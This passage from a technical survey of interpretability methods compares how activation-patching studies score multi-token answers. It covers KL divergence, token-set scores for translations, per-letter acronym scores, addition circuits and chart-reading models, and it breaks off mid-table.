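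Some models recall too few facts for any of these scores to work. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model with four parallel residual streams instead of one. Only 65 of the 21,919 CounterFact prompts (0.3%) passed their check that the model could recall the fact. The model seldom ranked the right answer among its top predictions, so they measured the effects of patches by the KL divergence between the original and patched next-token distributions.

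Peng and colleagues do not mention split answers as a cause. Llama-3's tokenizer splits few CounterFact answers, so weak knowledge is the more likely explanation, unless the tokenizer they used splits the answers much more often.

Comparing two answers would probably have kept many more prompts, since guessing would pass that check half the time. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the true object a higher probability than the false one in 77.8% of the CounterFact cases that Meng and colleagues tested, although the average gap was only 4.8 percentage points.

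A researcher can use every prompt with the KL divergence, but the metric also registers changes unrelated to the fact. Peng and colleagues describe their result as each stream's contribution to next-token prediction, a description the metric supports. If the KL divergence is computed only at the first position, it can miss a change from New York to New Delhi, as the first-token proxy can.

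## Translated words scored by sets of possible first tokens

A factual question, such as where the Space Needle is, usually has one accepted answer, but a word can have several valid translations. "Magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" are all valid French for "shop", and they begin with different tokens. If a researcher scores only "magasin", a model that prefers "boutique" looks wrong. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) instead adds up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin a valid translation.

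They use this score to test whether language models store a word's meaning separately from the output language. Each prompt gives five example translations and then a new word to translate, such as "cloud" from English to French. The prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be the first token of "nuage", which is "nu" in Llama-2 7B, the main model in the study.

### Moving a word or a language between prompts

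In an example from Dumas and colleagues, the original prompt translates "book" from German into Italian ("libro"), and the counterfactual prompt translates "lemon" from French into Chinese ("柠檬"). They copied the residual stream at the last position from the original run into the counterfactual run, one layer at a time. They then measured the probability of both words in both languages, averaged over 200 pairs of prompts.

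| Layer patched | Answer with a high probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 16 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the patch changes the language of the answer but not its meaning. Dumas and colleagues infer that the model determines the output language first and the meaning a few layers later. This order may be specific to translation, since Fierro and colleagues, whom they cite, found the reverse in factual recall.

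This result fits two hypotheses. The model may store meaning and language independently, or it may store each meaning in a language-specific form and translate it separately for every pair of languages. In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues replaced the states at the last token of the word to be translated, from one layer onward. When the replacement started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book", which neither prompt had asked for. Both hypotheses still allow this, because the model could be translating a German-specific form of "book" into Chinese.

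The third experiment used averages. Suppose each state is the sum of a meaning $c$ and a language-specific part $l_i$. The average over $k$ prompts about the same word in different languages is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(c+l_i)=c+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}l_i$$

The meaning survives averaging across languages. When Dumas and colleagues averaged states from five pairs of languages, the probability of the right Chinese word rose. If meaning and language were entangled, the average would be a mixture of language-specific words, and the model should translate it less accurately. Averaging over five prompts in the same two languages, with different example words, did not raise the probability. They saw the same improvement from averaging across languages in Llama-2 70B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

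The improvement is weaker evidence than it seems because Chinese was one of the five input languages, so one of the averaged states came from a prompt that contained the answer, the Chinese word for "book". The second experiment doesn't have this problem, since its original prompt was for translation from German to Italian.

### Which tokens count

The prompts and the basic score come from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). Wendler and colleagues read predictions from Llama-2's intermediate layers without patching them. They searched the vocabulary for every token that could begin the right word, with and without a leading space. For "flower", the set includes "f", "fl" and "flow". For Chinese and Russian words, they also counted the first byte of the word's encoding, because Llama-2 can represent a character as a series of bytes.

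Dumas and colleagues added synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. Let $F$ be the set of starting tokens of all the words for a concept $C$ in language $\ell$. The score is

$$P(C^\ell)=\sum_{t\in F}P(t\mid x)$$

The model can write only one token at this position, so the probabilities of the possible first tokens can be added, as they are for the valid years in the greater-than task.

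Dumas and colleagues may not have counted every short prefix. Their example set for "cat" in German contains "Katze" and "Kat" but not "K" or "Ka". They also forbid shared tokens between the answers they compare, yet "libro" and "limone" in their illustration both begin with "l", which is a token in Llama-2. Either the illustrated pair was not in their data or their sets are narrower than those of Wendler and colleagues.

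Whichever tokens are in the set, the score treats each one as if the model were certain to finish a right word after it. Let $r(t)$ be the probability that it does. The probability of a right word that begins with a token in $F$ is then

$$\sum_{t\in F}P(t\mid x)\,r(t)$$

The set score replaces every $r(t)$ with 1, so it can be too high but never too low. The example below uses invented probabilities for three runs in which the right answer is French for "shop". In run C, after writing "ma", the model finishes "magasin" 10% of the time and otherwise writes unrelated words such as "marteau" (hammer).

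| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "magasin" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "boutique" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| "commerce" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| "ma" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Score from "magasin" alone | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Set score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of a right word | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

Between runs A and B, the model only switches to a synonym. The set score correctly stays the same, while the score based on "magasin" alone falls by 80%. In run C, the set score is still 0.80, although the model will usually write something else.

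Short prefixes are riskier than they look from the formula. A tokenizer normally splits a given word in one way, and the model is trained on text split that way. If "magasin" has its own token, the model will rarely produce "ma" except to start another word, so including "ma" in the set adds almost only the probability of other words. Byte tokens have the same problem. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that have their own token, such as "花" (flower), and the first byte of "花" also begins 4,095 other characters. A safer set would contain only the first token of each synonym's standard split in that prompt.

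### When two sets overlap

A larger set is also more likely to share a token with the set for another answer. The extreme case is two answers spelled the same in different languages. Suppose an original prompt translates the German "Münze" into English, where the answer is "coin", and a counterfactual prompt translates the Italian "angolo" into French, where the answer is also "coin", the French word for "corner". A researcher patches the last position at an early, a middle and a late layer. The probabilities are again invented, and the sets include the prefix "co".

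| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token "coin" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Token "corner" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Token "co" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Score for "corner" in French | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Score for "coin" in English | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Score for "corner" in English | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

If the model behaves as Llama-2 did, the early patch leaves the French word for "corner" in place and the late patch produces the English word "coin". Both the language and the meaning have changed, but the scores in the two columns are identical. Scoring the complete word would not help because both answers are spelled "coin", so the researcher has to use a different pair of words.

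The overlap between "coin" and "corner" is easier to deal with, because the complete words differ and scoring all their tokens would separate them. Both sets contain "co", so the middle column counts its 0.20 twice, and the scores for "corner" in the two languages add up to 1.10.

Dumas and colleagues avoid both problems by discarding word pairs. They track five sets of tokens, one for each combination of the two concepts with Italian and Chinese, and one that pools the English words for both concepts. They shuffle all possible pairs of words, skip any pair where the concepts are the same or any two of the five sets share a token, and stop once they have 200. The 200 pairs cover 41 concepts in the original prompts and 38 in the counterfactual ones, so each concept appears about five times. They compute confidence intervals as if the pairs were 200 independent examples, so the intervals are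 probably too narrow. They do not report how many pairs they skipped.

Wendler and colleagues dropped words that shared a first token with their English translation. This matters when measuring the output language, because a shared token fits both languages. The counts in their paper give an idea of how many words this excludes.

| Language | Prompts from it into Chinese | Prompts from Chinese into it |
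|---|---|---|
| French | 118 | 57 |
| German | 120 | 104 |
| Russian | 115 | 115 |

Some words also dropped out because the automatic translation had failed, but the pattern is what overlap would produce. Many French words begin like English ones, as "photographier" and "photograph" both begin with "photo". German nouns begin with a capital letter, which makes them less likely to share a token with an English word, and Russian uses another alphabet. The remaining French words look least like English, so results for them may not hold for words the two languages have in common.

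The rule also catches only tokens shared among the answers that the researcher tracks. In run C above, "marteau" translates neither "shop" nor "lemon", so checking those two concepts for shared tokens would not remove "ma".

### Models with other tokenizers

The stage at which "lemon" appears in Italian was less pronounced in Llama-3, Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 than in Llama-2 7B. Dumas and colleagues suggest that these models compute the output language and the meaning in layers that overlap more. They don't discuss tokenizers, although the score for "limone" depends on how each model's tokenizer splits the word. They don't list Llama-2 70B, which has the same tokenizer as Llama-2 7B, among the models with a less pronounced stage.

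The tokenizer may therefore explain the difference, though vocabulary size alone probably doesn't, because Mistral's vocabulary is about as large as Llama-2's. Scoring complete Italian words in all five models would show whether the difference remains.

### Tests that read the complete answer

Dumas and colleagues also ran an experiment that didn't depend on first tokens. They inserted averaged states into a prompt that asks for a definition, then used a separate model to measure how similar the generated definition was to BabelNet's definitions. Definitions from the averaged states were about as good as those the model wrote when given the word directly, or better. This suggests that the averaged states carry a usable meaning, though a similarity score is too coarse to detect small errors.

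Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *When Meanings Meet*. They reused the averaging patch but rejected first-token scores because words such as "organ" and "organizer" may share a first token. Instead, they let the model write the whole word and counted it as correct only if it matched the expected translation. They preferred not to add synonyms, partly because dictionaries are less reliable for languages with little data.

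They studied 26 checkpoints from the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small multilingual model, using 256 pairs of concepts drawn from 398 nouns. Because they scored complete words, they had to exclude only pairs whose translations had a word in common. They also left English and both languages of the counterfactual prompt out of the average, so that the average could not contain the answer. For most language pairs, the model produced the patched-in word about as accurately as it translated that word normally, or more accurately. The main finding of Dumas and colleagues therefore holds, at least in this model, with a stricter metric and an average that excludes these languages.

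Exact matching has the opposite weakness of rejecting valid answers. EuroLLM translated the French "femme" as "woman" where the reference answer was "wife", and kept "balustrade" where the reference answer was "rail". Körner and colleagues therefore had native speakers label the outputs and count synonyms as correct.

The labels also showed that patching sometimes changed which meaning the model chose. Without a patch, EuroLLM copied the French "tour" into English unchanged, and with the patch it wrote "tower". Its translation of "avocat" changed from "avocado" to "attorney", the expected answer. Körner and colleagues conclude that some apparent gains come from such shifts rather than from better translation. Dumas and colleagues' improvement from averaging could have the same cause, since their score would rise whether the patch changed the chosen meaning or improved the translation. If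 the tokenizer split both "tour" and "tower" after "to", a set containing "to" could even miss the change from one to the other.

A researcher can combine the advantages of the two methods by scoring every token of every synonym. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of valid words for the two answers, and $S(w)$ the sequence log-probability of a word together with its closing quotation mark. The answer margin then becomes

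$$M=\log\sum_{w\in A}e^{S(w)}-\log\sum_{w\in B}e^{S(w)}$$

The quotation mark shows where the word ends, so these prompts need no separate word-ending correction, and the probability of "organ" no longer includes that of "organizer". If a tokenizer merges the quotation mark with the line break after it, the researcher has to add up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with the mark. Each patch needs one pass per synonym, so three French words for "shop" and one for "lemon" take four passes. But the researcher can keep pairs that share only an opening and has to exclude only pairs with a complete word in common.

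## Acronyms and sums scored at every answer token

A single score for a whole answer shows whether a patch changed the answer, but not which token changed. This matters when the tokens depend on different parts of the prompt, as the letters of an acronym do. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) patched GPT-2 Small and scored each of the three letters separately.

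### A score for each letter

One of their prompts is "The Cane Knee Lender (", which should continue with "CKL". They chose nouns that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into a capital letter with its leading space and the rest of the word, such as " C" + "ane". Only 381 of 6,775 common nouns split this way. They also required each acronym to be three tokens, one per letter. GPT-2 has single tokens for many common strings, such as "ABC", so only 2,740 of the 17,576 possible acronyms qualified. They then excluded X, Q and U, and report 1,154 remaining acronyms in one place and 152 in another. The 800 prompts use random nouns, so the model is unlikely to have memorized acronyms such as WVZ, for "Wreck Vibe Zipper".

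Let $a_i$ be the correct letter at position $i$. Its score is its logit minus the highest logit among the other capital letters:

$$D_i=z(a_i)-\max_{l\neq a_i}z(l)$$

The prompt for the third letter includes the correct first two, so it ends in "(CK". GPT-2's score averaged 2.22 over all letters and prompts. A model that guessed would score below zero, because the best of the wrong letters would usually beat the right one.

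García-Carrasco and colleagues convert 2.22 to a probability difference of about 90.2%. That appears to be the right letter's share of the two letters' combined probability, since $e^{2.22}/(1+e^{2.22})=0.902$. The difference between the two shares would be 80.4 percentage points. The 2.22 average doesn't measure how many acronyms GPT-2 would write correctly on its own, because a wrong first letter could affect the rest.

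The rival letter in $D_i$ can change from run to run. Suppose the third letter should be L and the logits in the original run are 10 for L, 8 for M and 6 for T. After a patch, they are 9 for L, 5 for M and 9 for T. The rival changes from M to T, so $D_3$ falls from 2 to 0, while the difference between L and T falls from 4 to 0. If T is the correct letter for the counterfactual prompt, the difference between L and T measures the effect better. This difference is also the answer margin between CKL and CKT, because both answers start with "CK".

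### Three ways to change the prompt

García-Carrasco and colleagues copied states from a counterfactual run into the original run, so a drop in the score means that the model needed the replaced information. They used three kinds of counterfactual prompt, shown here for the third letter. The original prompt is "The Cane Knee Lender (CK". The last column gives the approximate scale of their heat maps for patches to the residual stream.

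| What changes | Counterfactual prompt | Scale, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| The word behind the letter | The Cane Knee Tandem (CK | 5 |
| The earlier words | The Ego Icy Lender (CK | 1 |
| The earlier letters | The Cane Knee Lender (BJ | 2 |

Changing the word that the predicted letter comes from has the largest effect. In the early layers, the effect appears at the word's capital letter, and from layer 8 it moves to the last position, where the model predicts the next letter. Patching individual heads identified four that matter for all three letters: 8.11 (head 11 in layer 8, counting from 0), 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. García-Carrasco and colleagues call them letter mover heads. The heads' weights show that together they convert a capital letter with a leading space into the same letter without one, which is a different token. Patching the MLPs had no relevant effect.

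The earlier words matter less, and more heads are involved. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 move information from one word's capital letter to the next word's, and heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 move it to the last position. Replacing "CK" with "BJ" has a larger effect than replacing the earlier words, which suggests that the model tracks its position among the words mainly from the letters already written.

The effect of the earlier letters appears at the last position in every layer. This doesn't locate a mechanism. The last position holds a changed letter at the start of the computation and the prediction at the end, so a patch there can carry over the change at any layer.

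The full circuit has eight of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, the four letter movers plus heads 1.0, 2.2, 4.11 and 5.8. To test it, García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced every head's output with its average over the dataset, then restored the eight one at a time. With all eight restored, the scores matched or slightly exceeded the full model's. However, all the prompts have the same layout, so the averages still contain information about position. The test therefore doesn't show that these eight heads can determine the order of the words without the other heads.

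### What one total would hide

The first letter has no earlier words or letters, so two of the three changes cannot affect it. If changing the earlier letters lowered the second and third scores by 1.5 each, the average drop across all three letters would be 1.0. A patch that lowered every score by 1.0 would give the same average drop.

Scoring each letter separately also shows how much head 8.11 contributes to the score of the third and last letter. With all other heads averaged, restoring this head raised that score from about −1 to about 2, the largest such increase for any letter.

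The first letter depends more on position, since the model can't use earlier letters to find the right word. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to its input, but swapping the vectors of the first and third words' capital letters hardly changed where head 8.11 attended. García-Carrasco and colleagues then looked at how strongly each capital letter attends to the marker at the start of the text, which can indicate position because this attention generally weakens further into the text. When they swapped both the position vectors and this attention, the average prediction for the first letter changed from the first word's initial to the third word's. The second and third letters depended less on this signal. Averaging over the acronym would have made a strong effect on one letter look like a weaker effect on all three.

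The three letters' scores are not directly comparable. Patching the letter movers lowered the third letter's score more than the first's. García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute this to the model's more confident predictions of the third letter. A larger drop may therefore reflect a higher starting score rather than greater dependence on the patched head. Computing normalized restoration for each letter would distinguish these explanations.

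Adding up the three scores would not give the answer margin between two whole acronyms, because each $D_i$ compares two letters after the correct earlier letters. The margin would require scoring each letter of a rival such as BJT after the rival's own earlier letters.

### Two ways to add up KL divergences

The acronym scores require a correct letter and a set of wrong ones. Sun (2025), whose two metrics appeared earlier in the Marina and Marcus example, instead measured how much a patch changes the model's whole distribution of predictions. One experiment tests addition in Gemma-2 2B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. Each prompt gives three solved examples, then a problem of the form "a + b = ". The numbers a and b each have one to eight digits, giving 64 combinations of lengths.

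Let $P$ be the unpatched model's probabilities, $Q$ the patched model's, and $a$ the correct answer with $n$ tokens. Next-token patching forces the correct answer and adds up the KL divergences along it:

$$N=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,a_{<i})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x,a_{<i})\big)$$

Joint-token patching takes the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete sequences of $n$ tokens. The chain rule for KL divergence splits it by position:

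$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t_{<i}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,t_{<i})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x,t_{<i})\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the earlier tokens $t_{<i}$, weighted by their probability under the unpatched model. The first token has no earlier tokens to average over, so the two scores have the same first term. Their later terms can differ.

Suppose the prompt is "19 + 28 = ", and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct first digit, 4, and 0.4 to the digit 5. A patch changes the predictions after 5 by a KL divergence of 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms), but leaves the first-digit probabilities and the predictions after 4 unchanged. The next-token score is 0 because it measures only the change in predictions after 4. The joint score is $0.6\times0+0.4\times1=0.4$. If the patch instead changed only the predictions after 4,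 by 1 nat, the next-token score would be 1 and the joint score 0.6.

The zero may be correct, because once the model has written 5, every continuation is wrong and this patch can't affect the probability of 47. The next-token score suits a search for components that help produce the right answer, while the joint score suits a search for components that affect whatever the model writes. If the model gave 4 a probability of 0.99, the joint scores would be 0.01 and 0.99, and the choice of score would hardly matter.

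Sun used the next-token score for addition. Gemma's accuracy ranged from 95% on sums of two one-digit numbers to 3% on sums of an eight-digit and a six-digit number. On the hardest problems, the score is therefore computed on a forced answer that the model rarely writes itself, and the joint score might rank the model's components differently.

### The circuits for 64 kinds of sum

Sun scores each of more than 79,000 connections between components rather than choosing a set of components. Patching the connections one by one would take a forward pass per connection for every problem. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each state by the slope of the metric.

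A KL divergence needs a modified version of this method. It is zero without a patch and can't go below zero, so its slope at that point is also zero, and using that slope alone would give every connection a score of zero. Sun instead averages the slope at five points on the way from the unpatched state to the replacement.

Sun ranked the connections by score for each of the 64 combinations and computed the correlation between rankings. With a threshold of 0.4, all the combinations formed one group. With a threshold of 0.6, they formed roughly five:

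- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the second number has one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer

The main result is that these differences between circuits correlate with differences in accuracy. Gemma was right 70% of the time when it added a two-digit number to a six-digit one, but only 47% of the time with the numbers in the opposite order. The two orders also fell into different groups. Sun concludes that the model does not fully treat addition as commutative, and suggests that unstable circuits may cause failures to generalize, though the experiment does not test causation.

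The metric could account for some of the differences. Adding two one-digit numbers gives one or two answer tokens, while adding two eight-digit numbers gives eight or nine. A connection that affects only the first digit contributes to one term in either case, but the longer answer has many more terms that can raise other connections' scores above it. Its rank could therefore fall even if the model used it in the same way. The comparison between 6 + 2 digits and 2 + 6 digits avoids this problem because both orders have the same possible answers. For the other comparisons, ranking connections separately at each answer position, like the separate scores for acronym letters, would show whether the groups remain.

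It is also unclear how much the rankings would vary between two samples of the same kind of sum. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) criticizes researchers for often reporting circuits without estimating such variation, and uses attribution methods like Sun's as its case study. Sun compared circuits from random fifths of a dataset in a separate experiment on sports questions. The same comparison for addition would show whether a correlation below 0.6 is unusual.

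Sun also argues that Gemma reuses components within a group, so its errors compound as the numbers get longer. An exponential curve fits the accuracy for numbers of equal length with an $R^2$ above 0.99, but it has three adjustable parameters for eight data points. If errors compounded at a constant rate, each extra digit would reduce accuracy by the same proportion, but accuracy fell from 95% to 94% between one and two digits and from 48% to 22% between seven and eight. The close fit is therefore weak evidence for Sun's explanation.

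### The cost of the joint score

One forward pass with the correct answer appended gives the patched predictions at every position used in the next-token score. The joint score requires predictions after every beginning the model might write. For a two-digit answer, this means forcing each of the ten possible first digits. An eight-digit answer has $1+10+\dots+10^7 = 11{,}111{,}111$ possible beginnings, even if the model writes only digits.

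A researcher can instead estimate the joint score by sampling:

1. Let the unpatched model write an answer, choosing each token at random according to its probability.
2. Force this answer through both the unpatched and the patched model.
3. At each position, compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions.
4. Add up the divergences, and average the totals over many sampled answers.

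*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) recommends this procedure over simply averaging $\log P-\log Q$ for the sampled answers. The simpler estimate is also correct on average, but it varies more because it uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. It can even be negative for a given sample, although KL divergence is never negative.

In the example with 4 and 5, each sampled answer gives a total of 0 with probability 0.6 or 1 with probability 0.4. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}$, or about 0.49, so the average of 100 samples would estimate the true value of 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.05. That is precise enough to distinguish this patch from one with no effect, but not to rank thousands of connections with similar scores.

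The samples come from the unpatched model, so a researcher can draw them once and reuse them for every patch. Attribution patching still works because the sampled answers stay fixed while the patched state changes. The total compute is roughly that of the next-token score multiplied by the number of samples, plus the compute needed to draw them.

Sun uses a similar procedure in experiments on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. These experiments have no single correct text, so Sun forces a response that the model sampled. If the model sampled it from its ordinary probabilities, summing the KL divergences along that response gives a one-sample estimate of the joint score.

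### A change without a direction

Neither KL score shows whether a patch helped the target or the distractor. Suppose the model gives the first digits 4 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each. One patch raises the probability of 4 to 0.8 and another lowers it to 0.2, with 5 taking the rest. The KL divergence is 0.22 for both patches:

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.8}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.2}=0.22$$

One patch changes the logit difference between 4 and 5 from 0 to 1.39, and the other changes it from 0 to −1.39. A ranking by KL divergence would put a component that supports the right answer next to one that works against it. This is a problem when explaining why the model gets a sum wrong, but not when looking for everything that affects the output.

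Sun points out that other metrics can replace the KL divergence in both definitions. In the next-token score, a researcher could replace each term with the change in the correct token's log-probability. The total would be the signed change in the target sequence's log-probability. Subtracting the same quantity for a distractor gives the change in the answer margin.

*Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why models close nested parentheses incorrectly, uses a directional score for the next token. A component scores high if replacing its state makes the correct token less likely, the counterfactual prompt's token more likely, or both. In preliminary tests, attribution methods did not find circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour well enough, so the study used full activation patching. This result is another reason to check Sun's most important connections by patching them directly.

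### Whether single-token tasks are still the norm

In 2025, Sun wrote that almost all of the literature "deals with tasks that require only a single token output". García-Carrasco and colleagues had made a similar remark in 2024, and believed their acronym study was the first of its kind on a task with several output tokens. *Query Circuits* (2025) states that all existing methods for finding circuits focus on single-token outputs, which is too strong because both the acronym study and Sun's addition experiments came earlier.

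Researchers still commonly test new methods on single-token tasks. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), for example, evaluates its method on indirect-object identification, subject-verb agreement and multiple-choice questions. Such tasks are convenient because ready-made benchmarks let researchers compare their results with published ones without designing a new metric.

There are more exceptions now than when Sun made the remark. *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Körner and colleagues, and Huang and Liu all go beyond the first answer token. "Almost all" may therefore be out of date for work from 2026, although a few counterexamples aren't enough to tell how common such exceptions are in the literature.

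Studies of long outputs can patch hundreds of positions and still score only one token of the final answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches attention heads at every token of a model's written reasoning, then combines the results for tokens of the same part of speech because the effects at single tokens are noisy. The time this takes grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

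## Bar-chart values scored as complete answers

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, often have to read numbers off charts. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) patched two of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, and scored every token of the answer. Earlier patching work on vision-language models, such as *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), scored a single answer token.

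### Charts that differ in one feature

Niu and colleagues generated 500 bar charts with made-up names for the series and categories. Each prompt names a series and a category and asks for the exact value of the matching bar as an integer. There is one question for every bar, for a total of 5,932 queries.

The counterfactual input changes one part of the chart or the prompt. In the chart, this can be a bar height, the axis scale, the legend or the set of category labels. In the prompt, it can be the category asked about, the series or both. Replacement names have the same number of tokens as the originals and occupy the same positions, so every state in one run has a counterpart in the other.

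The patching results cover nine conditions with 500 queries each. A pair of inputs qualified only if both models gave the right integer for both inputs and the two integers differed, so the results describe only successful readings. This rule excluded 9% of the bar-height pairs but 37% of the axis-scale pairs, mainly because Qwen often misread one of the two scales.

The target is the right answer to the original input, and the distractor is the right answer to the counterfactual input. Niu and colleagues compute the answer margin in each run from the sequence log-probabilities $S_r(a)$ and report normalized restoration. All patches copy states from the original run into the counterfactual run.

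A first-token score could not have distinguished the original answer from the changed one in many of these pairs. The bar-height change moves the value by one axis step, either 5 or 10. If the model writes one digit per token, a change from 12 to 17 leaves the first token the same. The rules for generating the charts imply that the first digit stays the same in roughly 40% of the pairs that change by 5, or about a fifth of all 500 pairs. The axis-scale change doubles or halves the value, which always changes the first digit. Comparing the two conditions by first token would therefore lose many bar-height pairs but no axis-scale pairs.

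### The top of the bar and its body

For the main result, Niu and colleagues patched image tokens at the input to the language model. Each image token is a vector that represents a small square of the image. They compared two regions of the bar. The changed top is the strip between the old and new heights, and the unchanged body is the part that looks the same in both charts.

| Model | Changed top | Unchanged body | Difference (95% interval) |
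|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.783 | 0.328 | 0.455 (0.430 to 0.478) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.936 | 0.490 | 0.445 (0.420 to 0.471) |

The intervals are for the difference within each query, not for the separate averages. Patching the top restored more than patching the body in 94.6% of queries for Qwen and 95.6% for InternVL. The number of patched tokens doesn't explain this, because the top covers fewer tokens than the body (in Qwen, an average of 21.8 versus 53.2).

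The reason the body restores anything is less obvious. The image encoder combines information from different parts of the picture, so tokens for the body may also carry information about the bar's height. The selection rule may also contribute, because it assigns a token to every region its square overlaps, and a square that straddles the line between the body and the top therefore belongs to both. Repeating the patch without these shared squares would show how much they contribute.

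The size of the squares also affects the comparison between models. Qwen divides the image into a grid of 48 by 48 tokens, and InternVL into 16 by 16. In a second analysis of Qwen, Niu and colleagues expanded each selected token to a 3 by 3 block, which made the patched squares as large as InternVL's. Restoration from the top of the bar increased from 0.783 to 0.912, reducing InternVL's lead from 0.153 to 0.024. Most of that lead may therefore come from the difference in grid size.

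Niu and colleagues also used the metric to test how the models use the legend. After swapping two legend entries, they restored the legend's image tokens at one layer, which gave a normalized restoration of 0.967 in Qwen and 0.910 in InternVL. When they kept this patch but reset the series name in the prompt to its counterfactual state at a deeper layer, restoration fell to 0.541 in Qwen and 0.701 in InternVL. Resetting the category name instead left it at 0.932 and 0.909. So part of the legend's effect on the answer depends on states at the series name in the prompt.

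### How the two models split digits

The study's two models probably split numbers the same way, in which case it doesn't test the metric across tokenizers. Niu and colleagues don't discuss how either model splits them. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits, and *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) keeps that tokenizer. Cacioli lists the same split for Qwen2.5, and according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's language model starts from Qwen2.5.

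InternVL3.5-8B appears to use Qwen3-8B as its language model, but this should be confirmed because *InternVL3.5* (2025) covers a family of models. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* lists Qwen among the families that use one token per digit, and *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) finds that Qwen3.8 still does this.

If InternVL does use Qwen3, number splitting can't explain the differences between the two models. But in that case the results don't show whether normalized restoration is comparable between a model that writes 42 as two tokens and one that writes it as one. A chart-reading model whose tokenizer groups up to three digits, as MiniMax-M3.1-Flash's does, would provide that comparison. It would write every value in these charts as a single token, so its answer margin would be an ordinary logit difference.

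### When one answer is the beginning of the other

Suppose the two candidates are 4 and 40, and the model writes one digit per token. The score of 40 is the score of 4 plus one more log-probability, which can't be positive:

$$S_r(\text{40})=S_r(\text{4})+\log P_r(\text{0}\mid x,\text{4})\le S_r(\text{4})$$

So 4 never scores below 40, even if the model is certain to write 40. The solution is to include the token that ends the answer. For a chat model told to return only an integer, this is normally the marker that ends its turn. The complete score is then

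$$S_r(a)+\log P_r(\text{end}\mid x,a)$$

This is the counterpart of the word-ending correction for names, and simpler because only one token has to count as an ending.

Niu and colleagues define the score as a sum over the answer's tokens and don't mention an end token. Their code, which they plan to release if the paper is accepted, would show whether they append one.

The following example uses invented probabilities for the token after "4". The original answer is 4, the counterfactual answer is 40, and the model always stops after 40.

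| | Original | Counterfactual | Patched | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of answer | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 | |
| "0" | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 | |
| "5" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | |
| Margin without end token | 4.61 | 0.05 | 4.61 | 1.00 |
| Margin with end token | 4.55 | −4.55 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The patch makes the model write 45. When the score leaves out the end token, the patch appears to restore the original answer completely, although the model is no more likely to stop at 4 than before. When the score includes the end token, restoration is 0.50 because the patch has made 40 as unlikely as 4.

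This problem hardly affects the comparison between the top and body of the bar. With a height change of 5 or 10, the only possible pair of this kind is 1 and 11, and the original values start at 2. Changes to the legend, labels or prompt can pair any two bars in a chart, including bars with values of 4 and 40. Pairs like 4 and 40 are probably uncommon, since only about a quarter of the original values in those conditions are 12 or less.

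A missing end token can also distort a comparison between 4 and 9. The score of 4 then includes the probability of every number from 40 to 49, and the score of 9 includes that of every number from 90 to 99. A patch that made the model write 45 would look like support for 4.

### Adding or averaging the log-probabilities

Summing log-probabilities tends to favour short answers, because each extra token can only lower the total. Many researchers therefore divide by the number of tokens. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, scores answers by the exponential of their average log-probability, using teacher forcing.

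With averages, a shared prefix no longer cancels if the answers differ in length. Suppose the prefix has probability $p$, the target has two tokens and the distractor has three. The sums contain the same $\log p$, which cancels in the margin. The averages leave a remainder:

$$\frac{\log p}{2}-\frac{\log p}{3}=\frac{\log p}{6}$$

For $p=0.8$, the remainder is small (−0.037), and it would cancel out of the normalized restoration if $p$ were 0.8 in all three runs. But a patch can change $p$. The next example also uses invented probabilities. The target is 15, the distractor is 120, and the patch changes only the probability of their shared first digit. For simplicity, the scores leave out the end token.

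| | Original | Counterfactual | Patched | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.08 | |
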